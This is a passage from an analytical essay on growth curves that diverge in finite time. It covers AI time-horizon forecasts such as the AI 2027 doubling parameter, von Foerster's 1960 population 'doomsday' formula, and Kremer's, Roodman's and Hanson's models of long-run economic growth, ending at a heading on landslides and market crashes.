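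Measurements on shorter tasks show a less regular pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI improving at a constant pace would seem to accelerate through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down. This shows that equal multiples of human time are not equal increases in difficulty for AI. It doesn't refute Lifland, who expects substantial acceleration only for tasks that take weeks or months.

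### Shrinking doublings in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project built this acceleration into the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In one of its models, the project gave 45 percent weight to a horizon whose doublings each take a fixed fraction d of the time the previous one took, with d set at 0.9.

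If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many take

T(1 + d + d² + ...) = T/(1 − d)

If the first doubling takes four months (T = 4) and d = 0.9, the horizon diverges after 40 months. Four months is close to the recent doubling time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimate that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

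This is hyperbolic growth in another form. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time left before t*, and the curve satisfies dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + log₂(1/d), which is about 1.15. The next table shows how the results depend on d when the first doubling takes four months.

| d | Months to 1,000-fold | Months to million-fold | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 35 | 40 |
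| 0.92 | 28 | 41 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 51 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 38 | 73 | 400 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | never |

The time to a thousandfold increase varies by less than a factor of two, but the date of the singularity ranges from just over two years away to never. So the choice of d matters most to forecasters who think that automating a job requires a very long horizon. Lifland says that people disagree wildly about what level of capability full automation of coding requires.

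In the group's newer model, d applies to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Each doubling of the horizon needs an increase in effective compute, measured in powers of ten, that is a fraction d of the previous increase. If investment or chip production slows, the singularity moves later even if d stays the same.

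Two METR publications warn about the effect of this parameter. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that changing d can move the newer model's date for an automated coder, an AI able to replace a company's entire coding staff, from 2028 to 2049. The other, written in January 2026 by a main author of the original time horizon paper, gives almost the same range, 2028 to 2050. Its author sees a good argument for eventual super-exponential growth, but little data on how strong it will be.

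Lifland doesn't dispute the difficulty. The original value of d, 0.9, was a rough guess with no uncertainty range. For the newer model, Lifland estimated how hard different doublings would be, without first checking what those estimates implied for d, and also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data. The median is now 0.92, with about a 90 percent probability that d is below 1. Lifland says relying on intuition is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend and agree on how to extrapolate it.

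### The critique and the reply

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* models. It argued that they gave too much weight to super-exponential growth, fitted past data poorly, and ignored other curves that fit just as well but lead to very different futures. The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agrees about the other curves and attributes much of the poor fit to a bug in the code. It rejects the objection about super-exponential growth, saying that the original weight of 45 percent was too low.

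Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the probability of one arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The bug titotal found, which accounts for nine months of the delay, concerned the speed-up from automated research, not the value of d.

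Titotal objected that the date of the singularity doesn't depend on the current horizon. The formula T/(1 − d) contains only the current doubling time, T, and d, so a horizon that is now 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same date as one that is now 15 minutes.

The group replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on what the AI can already do. In its example, a 15-minute horizon takes five months to double and, with d = 0.9, diverges after 50 months. A one-millisecond horizon is almost 20 doublings further back, so its first doubling should take about 40 months, and it diverges after more than 33 years.

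This answers the objection, since in any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) the growth rate depends on the current level. But it doesn't make the forecast more reliable. Forecasters estimate the current doubling time from recent data and put it into the formula. If that estimate is 10 percent too low, the predicted wait for the singularity is also 10 percent too short. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the predicted wait.

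## What happened to the population singularity predicted for 2026?

The best-known growth singularity comes from a 1960 formula, which predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The actual population that autumn was about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), and it was growing by less than 1 percent a year. It is too early to say whether an AI time horizon will diverge on schedule.

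### Why more people might mean faster growth

The formula comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster was also a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

Von Foerster and colleagues started from the usual biological model, in which a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve. The researchers thought this pattern might not apply to creatures that can communicate. In game-theory terms, one fly's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, and in the limit all of humanity plays together against nature. A bigger coalition may be more effective,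 so the growth rate could rise with numbers.

They turned this into an equation by making the growth rate proportional to a power of the population N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

This is the growth equation from section 1 with r = 1 + 1/k, so it has a singularity for any positive k. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was

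N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent k was 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes r about 2.01, and each doubling takes about half the time left. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was 7 percent.

The date 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and two decimal places fix it only to within about four days. That left room for a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fitted date had an error of 5.5 years either way, so the range runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032 and has not yet ended. But that error measures only how widely the 24 points scatter around the curve. It assumes that population will keep following the curve, which was by far the most doubtful part of the forecast.

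Von Foerster and colleagues offered an argument for trusting the prediction. They calculated that, using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

### Ahead of schedule

*Science* printed several letters criticizing the paper in 1961. The demographer Ansley Coale was among the critics, and von Foerster and his two coauthors replied in the journal that year and again in 1962. Von Foerster defended the paper in a serious tone. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) reports finding in von Foerster's archive that he had written a withering reply to one letter before learning that the letter was a joke, and then had to revise it in a hurry.

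Meanwhile, people repeated the date without the equation. *‘Doomsday’*, a Reuters item in the *Press* (1966), quotes the scientist Robert White-Stevens, who expected 50 billion people on 13 November 2026 and a density of 10,000 per square mile of land. Under the equation, the population would pass that total more than three years earlier, and 50 billion people would come to only about 1,000 per square mile.

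Later checks seemed to favour the formula. James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (*Science*, 1975) and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (*Science*, 1987), both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, found population on or ahead of the curve. Current United Nations estimates are consistent with this, putting population about 12 percent above the formula's prediction in 1975 and 7 percent above it in 1987.

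The table compares the formula with those estimates in the middle of each year. The growth rates are yearly averages since the previous row.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
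| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 30% | 0.9% |

The two population columns cross in about 1993 or 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around then, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise says it worked until the 1990s.

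The actual growth rate fell below the formula's much earlier, in the mid-1970s. It had peaked at a little over 2 percent a year, somewhere between the early 1960s and 1970 depending on the revision of the data. For two decades after the rates crossed, the population grew more slowly than the formula predicted but was still larger than predicted. When Umpleby found it ahead of schedule in 1987, it was growing at 1.8 percent a year, while the formula's rate was 2.5 percent.

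Dividing the growth rate by the population would have shown that growth was no longer hyperbolic. In a hyperbola with an exponent close to 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so this ratio stays constant. In the 1960s, growth averaged 0.6 percentage points for every billion people alive. By the 1980s it was less than 0.4, and by the 2010s less than 0.2. This ratio is a better test of a hyperbola than the total population, which reacts far too slowly.

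The formula had to fail well before 2026, regardless of these data. If population can grow by at most about 4 percent a year, the formula could not have held much beyond the end of 2001 (section 4). Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so to match the formula by late 2022, each of them would have needed to have a baby every year, with nobody dying.

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". But their formula gives a density of one person per square metre of land only about 11 hours before the singularity, so every other limit would have mattered before literal crowding did.

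### Fewer births, not more deaths

Growth slowed because the birth rate fell. In the late 1960s there were roughly 35 births and 14 deaths a year for every 1,000 people in the world, so the population grew by about 2 percent a year. Now there are roughly 16 births and 8 deaths. If hunger or overcrowding had stopped the acceleration, the death rate would have risen, but it nearly halved.

Demographers call this pattern the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve. Birth rates stay high for a while, so the population grows quickly. Then birth rates fall too, and growth slows. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026). It also gives the UN's projection that the figure will drop below replacement level, the number needed to keep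 a population steady, around 2050. *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (IFLScience, 2026) reports a new analysis that found humanity is probably below that level this year. Population keeps growing for decades after such a fall because so many people are still young.

The 1960 paper was broadly right that technology would keep feeding the growing population. The feedback it described, in which more people produce better technology, is also central to later economic models such as Michael Kremer's (section 7). The predicted singularity failed to arrive because better technology and higher living standards stopped producing faster population growth once people used them to have smaller families.

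Cohen argues in Gibbs that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just over two children. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. Fertility has since fallen almost exactly that far without any worldwide mechanism. Some governments, above all China's, used coercion, but fertility also fell steeply in countries that didn't.

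A housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, anticipated this in a letter that MacEachern found. She wrote to von Foerster in November 1960, after reading about the paper, that overpopulation would soon cease to be a problem if women could have only the children they wanted. She was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters, and described other women whom doctors and the law had left with no choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said, but the equation had not accounted for whether women could choose how many children to have.

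### Did population ever follow one hyperbola?

The 1960 formula treats two thousand years as a single process. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examines that assumption with estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE. He plots 1/N instead of the population N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling toward zero and makes any departure from it easy to see. Physicists use the same plot for quantities that diverge at phase transitions.

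Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, finds several periods. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential and very slow, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. From 3000 BCE to about 1700 CE it was super-exponential and followed

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first term is ordinary exponential growth, and the second is the feedback from population size to growth. The second term exceeds the first when N passes 390 million, which happens around 1191 on the fitted curve. This curve also has a singularity, but not until 3130.

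Around 1700, population growth became about four times as fast. A curve of the same form fits the period from 1700 to 2000, but with new constants and a singularity in 2030. The new curve soon becomes almost a pure hyperbola, so on this account the hyperbolic period lasted about three centuries, not two millennia.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim about Elizabeth I. Someone who fitted Yakovenko's data in 1690 would have put the singularity in 3130, eleven centuries after the date in the 1960 paper. The 1960 formula also fits earlier populations poorly. It gives 16 million people in 10,000 BCE, compared with 4.5 million in Yakovenko's data. Estimates for these early periods are rough reconstructions, so the exact boundaries deserve little weight. Still, the later start of hyperbolic growth looks more believable than one law for all of history.

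Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population, by 17.7 parts per million for every extra billion people. That fits a feedback loop in which fuel supports more people, who then extract more fuel, although two series that both rise steeply will often correlate anyway. If Yakovenko is right, this complicates the argument of Bettencourt and colleagues that major innovations postpone singularities (section 4), because the Industrial Revolution shifted population growth onto a curve with a much earlier singularity.

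The weakest part of the paper is its account of how hyperbolic growth ends. Yakovenko rounds off the singularity with a formula from quantum physics:

N = C/√((t* − t)² + w²)

Far from t*, this formula reduces to the ordinary hyperbola. Close to t*, the width w, fitted as 32 years, keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at t* instead of diverging. The fit gives a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a different way to round off the singularity, in which population levels off and its yearly increase peaks at t*. Yakovenko rejects that proposal because the yearly increase peaked before 2000, decades too early for a singularity in 2030.

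A similar test counts against Yakovenko's own curve. Its growth rate peaks in 1998 at about 1.6 percent, while the actual rate peaked some three decades earlier at over 2 percent. Yakovenko suggests that the curve is rounded because the growth time (one divided by the growth rate) cannot fall much below a human lifespan. The curve's minimum is 64 years, but a growth rate of 2 percent means a growth time of 50 years, and Kenya's 4 percent meant 25.

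UN population estimates for 2026 already exceed the forecast maximum of 8.23 billion, though the World Bank series that Yakovenko used runs slightly lower. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, and only a catastrophe could close that gap by 2030. The forecast fall to 5.8 billion by 2062 would mean an average net loss of 75 million people a year, more than now die from all causes. The UN expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its projected peak earlier, and that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is fair, but allowing such a delay gives up the precision that made the 2030 forecast interesting.

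### Forecast, warning or joke?

As the date approached, an old argument about the paper's purpose revived. In 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science*, in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha, a complex systems researcher who knew von Foerster, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). According to Rocha, Birchenall gives due credit to the modelling and its early successes, but judges the paper as a failed prediction and misses that it was tongue-in-cheek.

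Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster meant it to show how hopeless a stationary model was and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced a change. Rocha also draws the broader lesson that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

There is good evidence that nobody involved expected the population to become infinite. TIME told its readers so in 1960, describing the equation as an attention-getting way to argue for population control. The subtitle in *Science* is also conditional, saying that population approaches infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia. The drafts MacEachern read show that von Foerster and colleagues revised their wording for effect, having originally written that humanity would "choke" to death.

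But Rocha's reading goes beyond the text. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations. They also presented the peoplo-stat as something people would have to build, with great difficulty, rather than a response that an adaptive system would produce by itself. Rocha's broader lesson may partly reflect von Foerster's later thinking, or how things turned out.

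Their 1962 reply was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", after the distinction that Rocha and Birchenall are still arguing over. A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, and a forecast is a claim that it will. The original paper is best read as a serious projection with a comic date attached. On that reading, they were not wrong about 2026, but the reading doesn't support using such a date as a forecast.

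### A regime change without a date

Population did go through a clear change of regime. For most of history, growth had been faster when there were more people and better technology, but within about a decade that relationship reversed for the world as a whole. This supports the modest reading from section 1, that the equation must fail before t*.

The ambitious reading, that t* roughly dates the upheaval, does much worse. The growth rate peaked about 60 years before November 2026, and the UN expects the population itself to peak about 60 years after it. Nothing in particular happened to population on or near the date. Counting the whole transition as the event, with 2026 as its midpoint, would make the forecast a success only by allowing a 120-year window, which is wide enough to include almost anything. The curve also gave no indication that the change would come through smaller families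 rather than famine or war.

Nor can a change of measure rescue the date, as it can for an AI time horizon (section 5).

The formula's good record up to 1990 is also weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it looks, because its best-known successes came in decades when population was growing almost exponentially. Starting from 3.0 billion people in 1960, constant growth of 1.9 percent a year, about the rate at the time, gives 4.4 billion in 1980 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Those figures match the actual populations and are closer than the formula's on both dates. By 2025 the exponential is also too high, at 10.4 billion, but the formula gives 131 billion.

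Over a longer span, no exponential curve comes close to fitting the population data, because the annual growth rate rose from less than 0.04 percent in the Stone Age to 2 percent in the 1960s. The acceleration that von Foerster and colleagues found was therefore real, but it had ended within about fifteen years of their paper.

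## Does the history of economic output point to a singularity?

World population no longer follows a hyperbola, but output per person has kept rising, so the long acceleration might continue in total world output. Roodman fitted a growth equation to 12,000 years of world output, and the fitted equation diverges around 2047. The forecast depends on a feedback loop between people and ideas, and on estimates of ancient economies that may be little better than guesses.

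### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived hyperbolic population growth from two older ideas in economics. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people have more than they need to get by, their numbers grow until income per person falls back to its old level, because a field can feed only so many people. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention, such as a better plough, once it exists.

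With a fixed amount of land, output Y depends on technology A and population p:

Y = Ap^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Income per person is Ap^(α−1). If population always adjusts to keep this constant, p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α = 2/3, population rises as the cube of technology, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

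If each person is equally inventive, technology's growth rate is gp, where g is inventiveness per person. Population's growth rate is 1/(1−α) times as high, which gives

dp/dt = (g/(1−α))p²

This is the equation from section 1 with r = 2, so population follows a hyperbola and diverges at t* = (1−α)/(gp₀), where p₀ is its starting value. Kremer mentions this divergence in a footnote and adds that falling birth rates prevent it.

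To test the model, Kremer compared population with its later growth rate in 37 periods since one million BCE. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Extending that line from the 1960 population of 3.0 billion gives a singularity in 2023, close to the date in the 1960 formula.

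Kremer also built a fuller model, in which population takes time to respond to better technology. In this model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise. Kremer assumes, based on modern evidence, that people above a certain income have fewer children, so population growth slows.

### Regions cut off by the sea

One of Kremer's tests uses a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised sea levels and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology and supported more people per square kilometre by 1500. The table compares Kremer's density estimates with the model's.

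| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The four regions also rank in this order for technology, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. These facts are good evidence that larger connected populations invent more, although the regions also differed in other ways, such as how many of their wild plants and animals people could farm.

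Kremer's comparison of population density in the Old World and the Americas is much weaker evidence for the hyperbola. He chose the value of g that reproduces the Old World's density, and with that value the model gives the Americas only about a sixth of their actual density. The chosen g is also about six times what the population data suggest. And a hyperbola with r = 2 that multiplies density 158-fold in 11,500 years reaches infinity 73 years later, so on these figures the Old World's population would have become infinite around 1573. Kremer calls his assumptions "heroic" and suggests that the starting population may be too low.

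### Rerunning history with random shocks

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He prefers output to population because it better indicates how much a society can invest in new ideas.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the growth equation informally as

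growth rate of y = sy^B + δ + random shock

Here y is GWP, s sets the pace, δ covers gains and losses that don't depend on the size of the economy, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. The returns parameter r is 1 + B. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent if δ is small. The shocks have lasting effects because a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, and so all its later growth.

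Roodman then simulated history from 10,000 BCE many times. Of the 20 runs he plots, one diverges by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't by 5000 CE. The median date is 1527. For runs that start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the singularity possible but not inevitable. But the probability that output never diverges was about 1 in 10^69. That calculation assumes the equation is right, so it provides almost no information about the chance that the equation is wrong.

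Roodman tested the equation by repeatedly fitting it to the data up to one date and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the next two data points, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. All four data points since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the equation were right, the percentiles should have been spread evenly. Instead, growth was faster than the equation predicted in the nineteenth century and has been slower than it predicted recently.

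The years since 2019 add to the problem. A power law with Roodman's exponent that diverges in 2047 has output growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026, for a total rise of 69 percent. Actual growth has averaged about 3 percent a year, and output has risen by a little over 20 percent. Restarting the same curve from today's output moves the singularity to about 2051, so seven years of waiting have brought it only three years closer. (Roodman's technical paper reappeared online in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019.)

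Roodman reads the result as a sign of instability and doesn't expect infinite output. If every input to the economy grows through reinvestment, as in the toy economy of section 1, the inputs either explode or decay. Steady growth appears only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. When Roodman adds natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turns into a collapse. He thinks the future could bring a boom, most plausibly through AI, or a crash, or some of both.

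### A few exponentials instead of one hyperbola

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explains the same acceleration without a hyperbola by treating the economy as a sum of parts, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part can start out too small to notice and later overtake the rest, and total growth speeds up when it does.

Hanson's best fit of this kind has four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, 58 for a stage that is hard to identify, and 15 for industry. Its average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which diverges in 2004. But a closer fit was to be expected, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three.

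A better test is whether the model can predict data it hasn't been fitted to. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicts 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. That is impressive, though Hanson's preferred version, which blends three modes and lets them interact, predicts only 22-fold growth.

In the preferred version, each mode grows over a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continues, output in the next mode would double every one to three weeks, or in "days, not years" according to the abstract of Hanson's later version. The timing is much less certain. The change would come in 2067 or 2075 by one way of counting, and in 1976 or 1996 by another.

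Roodman points out that an endless series of these modes would still produce a singularity. If each mode multiplied output a few hundredfold and lasted a hundredth as long as the one before, the total time would be finite while output grew without limit, which would satisfy both conditions of Ord's theorem from section 2. Hanson thinks an endless series is unreasonable because growth would soon reach physical limits.

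### Estimates built on other estimates

Before about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of population. Roodman's first figure is 4 million people times $400 each. DeLong (1998), whose output series Hanson used, took population figures from Kremer and inferred early incomes from population growth rates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that Angus Maddison's estimates, another standard source, rely heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years before 1500. Kremer's main data come from the same atlas, so agreement among these series largely reflects their shared source.

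Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph". In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defends the idea of continuous acceleration but agrees that the early numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

Whether population growth appears to speed up before 1500 can depend on the estimate for a single year. Kremer's data give 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037 percent a year in the first period to 0.061 percent in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, 50 percent higher, growth instead falls from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. Other estimates that Kremer reprints for around that time range from 133 to 300 million.

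Kremer argues that random errors should make the data look less hyperbolic. If a population estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow faster than they did. This argument works for independent errors, but not for errors that run through a whole series because its compilers filled gaps using the same assumptions. Kremer replies that McEvedy and Jones, if anything, expected population to jump after a major invention and then level off.

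Data from before the industrial period are consistent with either exponential growth or a singularity. Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, where zero means exponential growth and anything above zero means a singularity. Roodman objects that much of Garfinkel's critique tests whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, when any B above zero would be enough. Garfinkel accepts the point. A singularity therefore remains possible, but the pre-industrial data still don't show that B is above zero.

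### Was the Industrial Revolution a break?

Garfinkel leans towards the view that growth changed once, around the Industrial Revolution, and calls this change a "phase transition". The term here means a shift from slow to fast growth, not a singularity at t*.

The main argument for treating the Industrial Revolution as a break from earlier growth is that the causes of growth seem to have changed. Earlier societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, which limited how much each person could use, and much of their growth came from clearing land and spreading crops. Coal removed the energy limit, and organised research became far more important. Industrialisation also began in Britain when China was about as advanced and had perhaps 30 times as many people, but was making little technical progress. Kremer's model, in which larger populations produce more inventions, doesn't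 require the largest country to lead, because inventions spread across borders, but it doesn't explain why the breakthrough came in Britain.

Christiano replies that a model with a few separate growth modes has more adjustable parameters than a single accelerating curve, so we should prefer it only if it fits the data much better. He also argues that growth since 1500, the only period with fairly good data, sped up over several centuries instead of switching from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel answers that a transition spreading slowly around the world would also look gradual.

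Roodman concedes that acceleration may come in episodes, and that these may all be over. His results for the nineteenth century support this possibility, as does the break around 1700 that Yakovenko found in a 2025 analysis of population (section 6).

Growth can accelerate smoothly without leading to a singularity. Ronald Lee's 1988 model, on which Kremer built, links population and technology slightly differently and produces doubly exponential growth. As Ord notes, Kurzweil also thought the long-run data were doubly exponential. There is strong evidence that growth accelerated over the last five centuries, but poor evidence that a single hyperbola connects this acceleration to the Stone Age. The choice between a hyperbola and a double exponential comes mainly from the model.

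### When output stopped becoming people

World output grew by nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, faster than ever before, and has mostly grown by 3 to 4 percent a year since. Readers commenting on Roodman's article saw nothing puzzling in this, since models of early growth usually stop working at some point. But there is also a specific explanation, which uses a more general equation for research. Kremer takes it from the economist Charles Jones:

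dA/dt = gp^ψA^φ

The exponent ψ measures how much adding people increases research, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders it. Kremer finds that ψ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4 roughly match both the long acceleration and modern growth.

Now suppose that population rises as A^m, so that m measures how strongly better technology increases the number of people. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = (constant) × A^(ψm+φ)

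and A diverges if ψm + φ is above 1. In Kremer's Malthusian world m is 3, so the exponent is 4 and there is a singularity. Once extra income no longer leads to extra children, m falls to about zero and the exponent to 0.4. Technology still improves, but its percentage growth rate declines unless population keeps growing for other reasons. If population grows by 1 percent a year regardless, technology settles at ψ/(1 − φ) = 2 percent a year.

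The same equation can therefore produce both the acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Davidson (2021) makes this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, using falling birth rates to explain the change. In his post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that the lack of acceleration since 1880 is consistent with models in which ideas get harder to find, but looks like bad luck under Roodman's equation.

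In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at around 1.7 percent a year. Roodman takes this as a reason to doubt that population growth sets the pace of income growth. A likely explanation is that a rising share of people went into research, which made up for slower population growth. That share can't rise forever, so if this explanation is right, income growth should eventually slow.

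### Could AI restore the link?

In the old loop, a richer society fed more people, and some of them had new ideas. Today a richer society buys more machines, which don't come up with new ideas. AI that could do research would let society turn output into researchers again by building more chips. Models of AI that speeds up AI research (section 10) describe a narrower and potentially faster version of this loop.

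With Kremer's values of ψ and φ, a singularity requires m above 0.5, meaning that each 1 percent improvement in technology brings more than 0.5 percent more researchers, human or artificial. This looks easy to achieve if AI systems can do all the work, since a richer economy can afford more chips and better technology makes each chip cheaper to produce.

But the threshold depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ψ is 1 and φ is −2, m must be above 3, so even Kremer's Malthusian world, with m exactly 3, would have grown only exponentially. Garfinkel makes the related point that estimating a key parameter from more recent data may remove the hyperbolic growth from Kremer's model.

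Davidson examines a broader version, in which AI lets capital replace labour throughout the economy. Under that assumption, most of the standard models he considers predict "explosive growth", which he defines as more than 30 percent a year. Output growing at that rate would double in under three years, but it needn't reach a singularity.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife-edge" assumption. If returns to capital diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows, and if they increase slightly, output reaches infinity in finite time. Ord notes that economists make the same complaint about steady exponential growth, which requires r to be exactly 1 in the basic equation. Both complaints seem fair, given how much a small error in r changes the forecast (section 1).

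A more practical objection is that some inputs can't grow along with AI. Clinical trials take time, and land, energy and minerals are limited. But a fixed input doesn't by itself stop the acceleration. In Kremer's model, land is fixed and population still diverges, because better technology makes up for the shortage. The objection holds only if technology can't make up for the limited input. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus asked a similar question, how easily information can replace conventional inputs, and concluded in 2021 that a singularity was not near.

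For people who trust none of these models, Davidson argues from ignorance that we should assign some probability to growth speeding up greatly again, because it has done so before. Garfinkel largely agrees, arguing that a third jump in growth is quite likely even if there have been only two. This is a reasonable case for taking faster growth seriously, but it doesn't support predicting a particular date or infinite output.

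World output would be slow to show that the link had returned. The economic historian Anton Howes points out, in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, that even astonishing progress in a small sector barely affects the total. Suppose AI-run businesses make up 0.1 percent of the economy and double their output every year. In the first year they would add only 0.1 percentage points to world growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. About seven years later, they would make up a tenth of the economy and add 10 points a year.

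## Do fitted singularities predict landslides, eruptions and market crashes?

Landslides, eruptions and market crashes recur, so forecasters can build a track record, which they can't do for world population and output. Researchers fit curves with finite-time singularities, extrapolate them to a date and compare that date with what happens. The results range from useful warnings weeks ahead to predicted dates that shift whenever new data arrive.

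### One over the speed

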